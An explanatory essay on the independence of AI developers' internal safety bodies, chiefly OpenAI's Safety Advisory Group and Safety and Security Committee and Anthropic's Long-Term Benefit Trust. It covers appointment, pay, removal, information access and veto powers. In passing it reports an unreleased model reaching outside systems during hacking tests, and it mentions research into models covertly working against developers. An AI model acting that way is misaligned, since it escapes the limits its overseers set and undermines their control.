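# Whether internal safety boards stay independent when executives appoint and pay their members

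## What an internal safety board is and what independence requires

A safety board, whatever its official name, is a standing committee whose stated job is to review an organisation's risky decisions. In recent years, developers of advanced AI have set up such committees to judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. The members are often employees. The executive (the chief executive and their senior managers) hires them, pays them and can dismiss them. It is an open question how far people in that position can still say no to the executive.

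Suppose a researcher at an AI company sits on its safety committee. The company plans to release a model next week, but the researcher has read the test results and thinks the safeguards need another two months of work. The chief executive, who wants the launch to go ahead, chose the researcher for the committee, approves the researcher's bonus and can move the researcher to another team. Even without a threat, the researcher can see that a negative recommendation might lead to a smaller bonus or a transfer. Someone might also make an explicit threat. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

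### Staff committees, board committees and outside bodies

The researcher sits on a staff committee, a safety board made up of employees. The executive normally appoints its members. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) works this way under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

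A board committee consists of directors, who supervise executives on behalf of shareholders or, in a nonprofit, to serve its mission. The full board normally picks the committee from its own members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

Members of outside panels and trusts are not employees of the organisation. The company's directors, or a formation committee set up by the company, usually choose the first members. According to Schuett and colleagues, the panel itself usually chooses the later ones. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board, is the best-known example among AI developers.

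Few developers have all of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety rules of twelve companies. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, and no other company scored above 25% on that item. Only G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee of managers. Three companies gave their directors a defined role in overseeing AI risk, and only Anthropic described a clear supervisory body beyond the board. The scores measure published text, so a company with a good committee would score badly if its published rules gave little detail.

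There are reasons to have both employees and outsiders oversee safety. Employees hear things, know whom to ask and understand how the company works, but they have little protection from reprisals and management can disband their committee at will. Outsiders are better protected but lack this inside knowledge. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides the work along these lines. Under its standard arrangement for larger companies, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company handles severe risks, while a senior manager who does not also run research or product development monitors this from inside.

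### Six questions about independence

"Independent" can mean that a member has no boss in the company, that nobody can fire the member, or that the board can stop a launch. It helps to consider each of these separately.

An executive who appoints the members of a safety board can choose people with similar views, and so has no need to pressure them afterwards. Filling a supervisory body with people who owe their seats to the person they supervise is called co-option. Schuett and colleagues would let a board choose its own later members, because otherwise the company could influence it over time. More mildly, Caputo (2024) proposes in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that directors should have to ratify the executive's choices for a staff committee.

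The money for a safety board almost always comes from the company in the end, so it matters whether the company can stop paying after an unwelcome decision. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds its Oversight Board, a panel that rules on which posts may stay up, through a trust that it pays several years in advance. Axon, which makes tasers, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. A professor with a full-time job elsewhere can give up that income more easily than a researcher with a mortgage can give up a salary from their only employer.

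A board's independence depends partly on who can remove its members and on what grounds. Caputo's model is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. A president can dismiss them only for cause and cannot replace them all at once. For AI ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues want removal to require a special majority and a special reason, which can never be the substance of a member's decisions. These rules offer little protection if the executive can abolish or reshuffle the whole body. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, an account the company disputes.

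A board's independence depends partly on who controls its information. An outside board sees public material and whatever the company hands over, and the company can withhold things, delay them or bury them in long documents. Directors have the same problem. Caputo pointed out that OpenAI's board relied on staff groups to tell it about dangers, and that the chief executive controlled who sat in those groups. Outside evaluators whom OpenAI let in during November 2026 had a similar problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that their access was much more restricted than the "employee level" that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised.

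Safety bodies range from those that only give advice, which executives can override, to those that can delay a release or reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) put the SAG at the advisory end of this range and the SSC, which can delay a release, nearer the other end. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI take away its leadership's power to override the SAG. An outside board can bind a company by contract, but even then, as Schuett and colleagues observe, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach.

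A board's independence depends partly on whom it may speak to. If it may report only to the executive, a warning the executive ignores goes no further. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes detailed terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, which studies whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not include what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. These terms are well ahead of the norm a year earlier, when none of the twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators'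 findings.

Axon's ethics board shows how a body can pass one of these tests and fail another. Its eleven members were outsiders, Axon was not their main employer, and they were free enough to criticise the company in public. In 2022, Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, and nine of the eleven publicly resigned. The members had financial independence and could speak freely, but they had almost no access to information or power to block decisions. A staff committee at an AI lab tends to have the opposite profile. It reads every test result, but its members depend on the executive for their living. Any index that combines the six answers into one number will miss these differences, because a single bad answer can undo five good ones, as when a member has a veto but the executive can replace them before the vote.

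### Independence on paper and in practice

All six questions concern formal independence, which comes from the rules on appointment, pay, removal and powers. Independence in practice is the readiness to reach and report findings that the executive dislikes, and it is visible only in how a board acts. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on 17 November 2023. Caputo recounts that within days Altman had returned and that board had been replaced.

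Political scientists have measured the gap for state regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compare formal scores, built from items such as length of term, dismissal procedure and source of budget, with scores for independence from politicians in practice. For 16 European regulators the fitted line is

independence in practice = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence,

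with a standard error of 0.43 on the slope, and formal independence accounts for about 5% of the variation. The Dutch telecoms regulator had strong rules and little independence to show for them, while Germany's financial regulator was more independent than its rules implied. The two scholars conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the real thing.

The counterexamples support that conclusion, but the regression supports very little. With 16 cases, the 95% range for the slope runs from roughly −0.55 to 1.29, which is consistent both with formal rules having no effect and with formal independence carrying over one for one into practice. However, in *Shall the law set them free?*, a larger study of agencies in seven sectors across seventeen Western European countries, Hanretty and Koop (2012) found that formal independence was an important determinant of independence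 in practice, as were the rule of law and the number of actors whose consent a politician needs before punishing a regulator. They inferred independence from how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government, and from how long heads lasted in general. This is a reasonable proxy, but a head who always obliges the government also keeps the job, and so would be counted as independent.

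Under their definition, an agency loses independence when politicians offer it inducements or make threats, and also when it merely takes their preferences into account. By that standard, the researcher who softens a recommendation before anyone has said anything is already less than independent. The findings apply only loosely to companies. A regulator has a statute behind it and courts to enforce it, whereas the executive or the directors can usually rewrite a company committee's charter, so written guarantees of independence probably offer less protection in a company.

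It is also hard to tell from a committee's conduct whether it is independent. A committee that has approved twenty launches out of twenty may be captured, either because its members are afraid or because the executive picked people who never see a problem. But it may also have approved them all because the launch teams know what it will reject and fix those problems beforehand.

A committee's tally of objections is hard to interpret without knowing how many launches deserved one, which is usually what is in dispute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent committee objects to 80% of bad launches, a captured one objects to 10%, and neither ever objects to a good one. If one launch in twenty is bad, the independent committee has a 44% chance of approving twenty launches in a row and the captured committee has a 90% chance, so a clean record only doubles the odds of capture. If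 half of all launches are bad, those chances fall to about four in 100,000 and 36%, and the same record is strong evidence of capture. Better evidence comes from plans that changed before the vote, occasions when the executive plainly wanted something the test results did not support, and what members say after they have left.

### Salary, shares and career

The financial interest of an employee on a staff committee typically consists of three separate ties to the company, and a rule that removes one can leave the others in place.

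Salary is the executive's most direct influence over a board member. It depends on the member's fear of losing pay or a bonus, so it works only if the executive knows how the member voted and can act on it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists the wish to keep high pay as one reason employees may withhold or alter what they tell reviewers. Protection from dismissal weakens this influence if it also covers bonuses. The fund Caputo suggests for safety staff, which would not depend on the company's growth, would also weaken it.

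Owning company shares can influence a board member even if nobody puts pressure on them. If delaying a launch lowers the share price, a member with most of their savings in company stock loses money, even if the ballot was secret and they have the job for life. People outside the company can have the same conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own stock in the companies that build it. Shareholders can also have a financial reason to oppose a launch, because a disaster could ruin both them and the company. But they have no financial stake in preventing harm to strangers unless courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it. The remedy is for members to sell their shares or never hold any, and Caputo reports that Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company.

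Career prospects can still compromise the independence of a member with guaranteed pay and no stock. When a one-year term on the committee ends, the member goes back to an ordinary job under the same managers, and may later want work at one of the few rival labs, where reputations spread. This is why Gilardi and Maggetti's list of indicators includes whether an appointment is renewable and how often people move between the regulator and the industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. None of these safeguards addresses loyalty to colleagues, which can keep people quiet even when no money is involved.

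### What different kinds of evidence can show

Charters and published frameworks show who holds which power, but not whether anyone would dare to use it. Press reports and company disclosures document real clashes, mostly those that somebody leaked or chose to publish. An economic model of monitoring can prove that a given incentive leads to silence under stated assumptions, which may not describe any actual firm. Experiments that vary who picks or pays an inspector come closest to isolating a cause, though their settings differ from an AI company with a launch date. Statistical studies of directors, risk officers and workplace safety committees cover many organisations, but those that choose independent members may differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers can trace over decades what happened when paid officials filled the party congresses and union conventions meant to control their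 leaders, but they have no comparison group. Surveys of safety staff show how much pressure people feel, but not whether it changed a decision. Official inquiries, such as those at Boeing and NASA, obtain documents that outsiders never see. They usually follow a disaster, so they provide little evidence about committees that worked. Statutes and court rulings establish what protection a monitor can claim, but not how many monitors decided to keep quiet.

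## The written rules of AI developers' safety bodies

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to answer most of the six questions about their safety bodies. The table compares the written rules for OpenAI's staff committee, its board committee and Anthropic's outside trust, as of late 2026.

| | SAG (OpenAI staff) | SSC (OpenAI Foundation directors) | LTBT (Anthropic's outside trustees) |
|---|---|---|---|
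| Who appoints members | The chief executive or a delegate, who also picks the chair | No rule in OpenAI's agreements with two states; presumably the Foundation's board | The sitting trustees |
| Term and removal | One year, renewable by the executive; no limits on removal | No rule in those agreements | One-year terms |
| Pay and shares | No special rule for members | No rule in those agreements | Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock |
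| Information | Test reports on every covered model; can ask for deeper tests | Briefings from executives; the chair receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive | Regular briefings from the company; can request outside reviews |
| Power over a launch | Recommends only | Can require safeguards or halt a release | None directly; elects a majority of directors |
| Who hears its warnings | The executive; staff can request a summary | The Foundation's board | The directors it elects |
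| Who can change its rules | The executive | The Foundation's board, after notifying California's attorney general | Anthropic, for the trust's powers over outside reviews |

Of the three bodies, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the most information but the least power to decide. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depend least on executives, but they have no direct say over a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch, but little is public about who could remove its members.

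### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Under the April 2025 version, the group consists of company leaders from different departments. It deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

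Suppose a new model might be able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, the framework's threshold for "High" capability in biology. Staff test the model and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the company would prevent misuse. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so a member who wants a two-month delay has to explain why a less disruptive measure would not be enough.

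The SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and can therefore reject a negative recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by withholding its advice. An executive in a hurry may find it more useful to decide before the group makes a recommendation than to reject one, because there is then no written objection to explain later.

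OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this combines continuity with fresh perspectives, which is sensible, but a one-year term gives members much less protection than tenure would. The framework lists no grounds for removal, and an executive who dislikes a member's judgment can wait for the term to end and not reappoint them. The framework also doesn't provide for staggered terms, so the executive could replace the whole group at once.

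At OpenAI, the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. If seven of eight members think the safeguards are inadequate and the chair disagrees, the framework's wording allows the chair's view to become the group's recommendation. In practice, a chair may well pass on the majority's doubts, but an executive who wants a favourable recommendation needs the support of only one member, the chair. OpenAI expects the role to rotate and leaves the timing to leadership.

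The framework has no rules on SAG members' pay, bonuses or shares. The members are employees, so their salaries, shares and careers all tie them financially to the company. Leadership also controls the budget for the work itself, including any extra work on safeguards the SAG thinks necessary.

The group does have very good access to information. It reads both reports on every covered model and can seek opinions from outside experts. It also has a few powers of its own. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether a new product falls under the framework when that is unclear. The second power matters because a company can avoid an awkward review by classifying a launch as a minor update.

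The SAG's rights to speak to others are weaker. OpenAI records the reports made to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. This may be the group's best protection, since staff could find out that an executive overrode it, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through a separate channel. But it works only if somebody asks for the summary. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the appendix on decision-making does not require it to announce when leadership rejects the group's advice.

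That appendix doesn't give the SAG a way to report directly to the directors either. The SSC can review decisions and require reports, but the reports come from leadership. SAG members may meet directors anyway. OpenAI promised regular contact between the SSC and representatives of the safety and security teams in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Such contact is useful, but a SAG member whom leadership has just overruled would be safer with a written right to take the disagreement to the SSC.

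Leadership also decides whether to change the framework. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject. An executive who finds the SAG's powers inconvenient can therefore reduce them by the same procedure used to approve a launch, although the directors may reverse the decision.

### The 2026 revisions

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. It covers smaller disasters than the 2025 framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The SAG's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a model's risks, and the group is one of seven parties that may propose changes to the rules. OpenAI refers readers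 to the appendix of the 2025 framework for further detail on how it decides about launches, so the rules on appointment and override did not change. OpenAI (2026) called the 2025 framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and advocates at two groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The old framework makes the SAG responsible for judging threat models, capability thresholds and safeguards. The new document omits those duties, even though it is the one whose breach can bring penalties under California law. It refers readers to the old appendix only for "additional detail". OpenAI could cite that reference in reply to this criticism, but it seems a weak basis for fining a company that ignored its safety board.

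OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal hacking tests, and that the company paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it worked on safeguards and the new version of the framework.

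The incident exposed a gap in the rules that the SAG applies. The framework has a "Critical" level above "High", but the 2025 version specifies no safeguards for it. OpenAI had expected to add them before any model reached that level, and until then the written rule was to halt further development of any model that did. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated its Astra model as critical in hacking ability without having added these safeguards to the framework. A staff committee that objects can cite the rule requiring a halt, but if the executive prefers to improvise safeguards, the committee has no agreed standard for judging them inadequate.

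The rewrite does not seem to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes determinations that "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the oversight of the SSC. The word "may" could be a deliberate weakening of the 2025 rule, under which the SAG reviews the reports for each deployment in scope, or it could be loose wording in a web page for general readers. The April 2025 text remains the latest detailed public account of who appoints the SAG and who can overrule it.

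### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) supervises the executive's decisions. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, the committee had authority to delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns.

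The committee's current position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit on the public's behalf, agreed not to object in return for commitments. These are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

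Under these terms, the SSC can require the company to add safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore act on its own judgment that a launch is too dangerous, without proving that anyone broke the *Preparedness Framework*. The California agreement also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

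It is hard to know how far that right extends. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". If the committee wanted two more months of tests and the company replied that the launch date was a commercial matter, whether the committee could insist would depend on contract language that no outsider has read. The California agreement describes the approval right as consistent with the practice before the reorganisation, but little about that practice is public.

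A second commitment depends on the same boundary. When the company's directors decide a safety or security issue, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule, which also applies to SSC members, is unusually strong for a company with outside investors. The directors could easily evade it if they could classify a hard decision as an ordinary business one.

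#### Who sits on the committee

The SSC belongs to the Foundation so that its members can supervise the company from outside, but the Foundation's board and the company's board consist almost entirely of the same people. At the time of Not For Private Gain's review, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other SSC member was supervising a company they helped direct. Sam Altman sat on both boards and was the only member of either who worked for the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who were appointed to both boards in July 2026, each run a business that is an OpenAI customer.

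Customers and investors can be good directors, but they may have reasons to want a product released on time. The agreements require a majority of independent directors on the company's board and let that board decide who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry that could affect their judgment. It accepts that these directors would pass a narrower test that excludes only employees and managers.

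To limit the overlap, the attorneys general barred the chair of the SSC from being a director of the company and required at least one more director to sit only on the Foundation's board within a year of the reorganisation. Paul Christiano joined that board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, some weeks before the deadline. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, led OpenAI's work in that field from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. His appointment appears to meet the requirement, although Not For Private Gain's review from the same month still listed the second seat as unfilled.

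Kolter and Christiano are both observers on the company's board. The agreements entitle the chair to attend every board and committee meeting and to receive everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano as a non-voting observer. Observer status is arguably better for a supervisor than a board seat, because an observer learns about a planned launch when the directors do, while there is still time to object, but has no vote to defend later.

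Neither agreement sets rules for choosing the committee's members, apart from the conditions on the chair, or covers their terms, their pay or the grounds for removing them. The Foundation's board presumably decides these things, so a board made up mostly of the company's directors, including Altman, could change who sits on the committee that supervises the company. Neither the announcement of Christiano's appointment nor his own statement mentions pay or shares.

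The choice of Christiano is nevertheless some evidence against co-option. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and put that risk at 15% over three years. An executive who wanted a docile committee would be unlikely to choose someone with those views. But the board was free to choose someone quite different, and the published terms would allow it to do so next time.

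#### Money, staff and enforcement

The Foundation has its own financial interest in the company's success, a stake that Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. If a long delay lowers the company's value, the Foundation has less to spend on medical research and its other causes. SSC members do not receive that money themselves, so their conflict is milder than that of an employee with savings in company stock. Still, the board that oversees safety also wants a large endowment, and its members can tell themselves that the money will do good.

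The company must give the Foundation any staff, technology and other resources it reasonably requires, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about how much. This is a better arrangement than the SAG has, since leadership sets the budget for the SAG's work. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the SSC had any staff of its own, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated when questioned at a 2026 trial that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research, and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

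The SSC's members are part-time directors. Without staff, they have to rely on briefings from the executives who want the launch. Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to ask good questions, but someone still has to alert them to the issues they should ask about. The company's chief compliance officer and an outside law firm also give the directors who sit on both boards an annual course on their duty to put the mission before private interests.

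The biggest difference between the SSC and an ordinary company committee is outside enforcement. OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court hears disputes. The Foundation must also notify the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority. The attorney general has no express veto over such changes, but the agreement provides that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would be a breach. These terms protect the committee's powers much better than they protect its members.

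The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's own board decides whether to give up those shares. It must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to weaker rights for the shares.

The SSC's role in setting the rules appears to have shrunk. In September 2024 OpenAI planned to have the committee approve a single safety framework for model launches. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, leadership decides on changes after hearing from the SAG, and the board may reverse the decision. Under the newer May 2026 framework, the company presents material updates to the SSC "for oversight". The committee can still object to a weaker rule, and its power to halt releases gives the objection some force. But halting a release is a drastic response to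 a change of wording, so a committee might accept several small changes before using that power.

### Anthropic's officer, staff channels and trust

Anthropic has relied on one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, for much of the internal work. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, the officer managed the policy, and employees could anonymously report possible breaches to them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the job in October 2024.

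A co-founder such as Kaplan is much harder to intimidate than the researcher on a staff committee, since nobody is likely to threaten his bonus over an unwelcome finding. But a founder who runs research has a great deal of money and reputation tied to the company's success, and is one of the people whose decisions most need checking. The European code calls for the oversight role to go to a senior manager who does not also run research. An officer who does both is also poorly placed to receive complaints, since an employee who thinks the research leadership has broken the policy would be reporting it to one of those leaders.

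Anthropic has since added more ways to make such complaints. A page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026), describes a revised policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation, which the company adopted internally in February 2026 and published in March. The revised policy also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could be important because many worries about safety begin as a suspicion that something is slightly wrong, and an employee may not want to formally accuse a manager on that basis.

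Anthropic has also changed the commitments that the officer and the staff can hold it to. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse what it calls a walk-back on commitments to pause development. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Without a rule that requires a pause, an employee who wants one has to ask executives for a favour that may cost the company a lot of money, rather than ask them to keep a promise.

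#### The trust and outside reviewers

The LTBT gained a more direct role in safety reviews in April 2026. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the dangers from its models. The August 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, includes a long argument about whether models might secretly work against their users or developers. Under version 3.2 of the policy, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers the company selects. The company must also brief the trustees regularly.

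Because the trustees must approve reviewers, Anthropic cannot hire a friendly one over their objection. Anthropic still makes the first selection, though, so the trustees can reject a bad candidate but not propose a better one. The right to request a review gives them some control over its timing, but they will know when to use it only if the company's briefings are frank. None of the three powers lets the trust stop a launch, which would require it to persuade or replace the directors it elected.

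These powers also come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company revises often. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, the latest being version 3.4. Frequent revision can be reasonable because the technology moves quickly, and the April changes strengthened the trust. But Anthropic could remove in one revision a power it granted in another, and no attorney general has a written agreement to prevent that.

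The trustees are better protected from the executive than the members of the SAG. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, trustees served for one year and the sitting trustees elected their successors, so a trustee who annoys the chief executive can stay by keeping the confidence of the other trustees. The SAG's terms are just as short, but its members need the chief executive's confidence to stay. Trustees may not directly hold company stock, but that rule doesn't cover what they are paid for their work or who sets the amount.

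#### How Anthropic's votes divide

Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (2026) describes the division of voting power set out in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a joint company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

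Public shareholders therefore have almost no power over Anthropic, which could help or harm safety. Investors who want a faster launch cannot vote out directors who delay it, as they might at an ordinary listed company, but they can also do little if the founders move too fast. The only formal check on the founders is the majority of directors whom the trust elects, and those directors have to supervise colleagues who control most other votes. Kaplan, a co-founder, is one of those colleagues.

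The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so the trustees' independence depends partly on who can amend it and how many votes that takes. If the founders' shares counted towards the vote, the people the trust is meant to check would have a large say in whether it survives. Requiring the trustees' own consent would protect it much better.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

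Much less is public about the other four large American developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded companies' published rules in 2025, scored all four far below OpenAI on advisory committees.

Outsiders therefore can't answer most of the six questions. A company can announce that senior staff review every model without disclosing who they are, who chose them or what happens when they disagree with the chief executive. OpenAI's rules for the SAG are weak on nearly all these points, but critics know this because OpenAI published the rules. A low score for the SAG's independence is therefore no reason to think that reviewers at a less open company find it easier to say no.

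## What AI developers' safety bodies have done in practice

OpenAI's rules let the chief executive overrule the staff committee, and Anthropic's rules let the trust replace most of the directors. Neither company publishes how often anyone has used these powers. Most of what outsiders know comes from resignations, dismissals, leaks and company announcements.

### Google, Axon and OpenAI's old board

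In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Under this pressure, Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. Google had chosen the members and could abolish the council at will, and they had no power to object. The council never met, so nobody can know whether its members would have stood up to Google's executives.

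Axon's ethics board stood up to the company over taser-equipped drones. In 2022, a majority of the board voted against even a limited trial with the police. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put the drones in schools anyway. He paused the project within days, as nine board members prepared to resign. The board could not stop the announcement, but the resignations made it harder for Axon to continue the project. It is unclear how much they mattered, because many other people were attacking the plan at the same time.

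OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, which Axon's advisers lacked. In November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, later joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

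The employees had money at stake, because a sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion was pending when the board dismissed Altman. Many may also have thought that the board had treated him unfairly, and the board had explained its decision badly. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concern about product safety was not the cause. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how directors handle a dangerous launch, but much better evidence that a written power to dismiss the chief executive may be useless if staff and investors side with the chief executive.

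### The first Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its first SSC in May 2024, shortly after it lost the two leaders of its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future AI under human control. One of them, Jan Leike, publicly complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that it was fine if meeting the company's safety standard delayed releases (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company.

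Altman and five senior employees who answered to him, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security, held six of the new committee's nine seats. The other three members were directors. IT Brew's *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* adds that the committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards before reporting to the full board, on which Altman also sat. OpenAI promised that outside experts would help, but named only two and did not explain how much influence they would have.

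In September 2024, Altman left OpenAI's safety committee and the company gave the committee the power to delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Previously, the committee could only make recommendations. The change followed months of criticism. In June, current and former employees argued in a public letter that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that custom-built governance structures would not change this. In July, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. Outside pressure probably contributed to the change, though OpenAI never said so.

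Three of the five employees on the first committee had left their roles by the end of 2024, while the chief scientist and the head of security stayed in the same or similar ones. In July, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness, to work on AI reasoning, though the company said he would still work on safety (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). John Schulman left for Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng left in November. No public evidence shows that OpenAI punished any of them for what they said on the committee, and many other senior people left in the same period. But a committee that loses most of its staff experts within six months will find it hard to keep track of what the company promised or to press an objection for long.

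### Changes of safety leadership in 2025 and 2026

Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, held the role for less than a year. In April 2025 he announced that he had given it up and become an "intern" on a healthcare team at OpenAI. The company said it had already put all its safety governance under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. The next day it published the new *Preparedness Framework* without naming the group's members.

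That week OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Outsiders can't tell whether the SAG made that decision, agreed with it or never heard about it. Without a list of members, they also can't check how many stay when their one-year terms end, or what happens to the careers of those who object.

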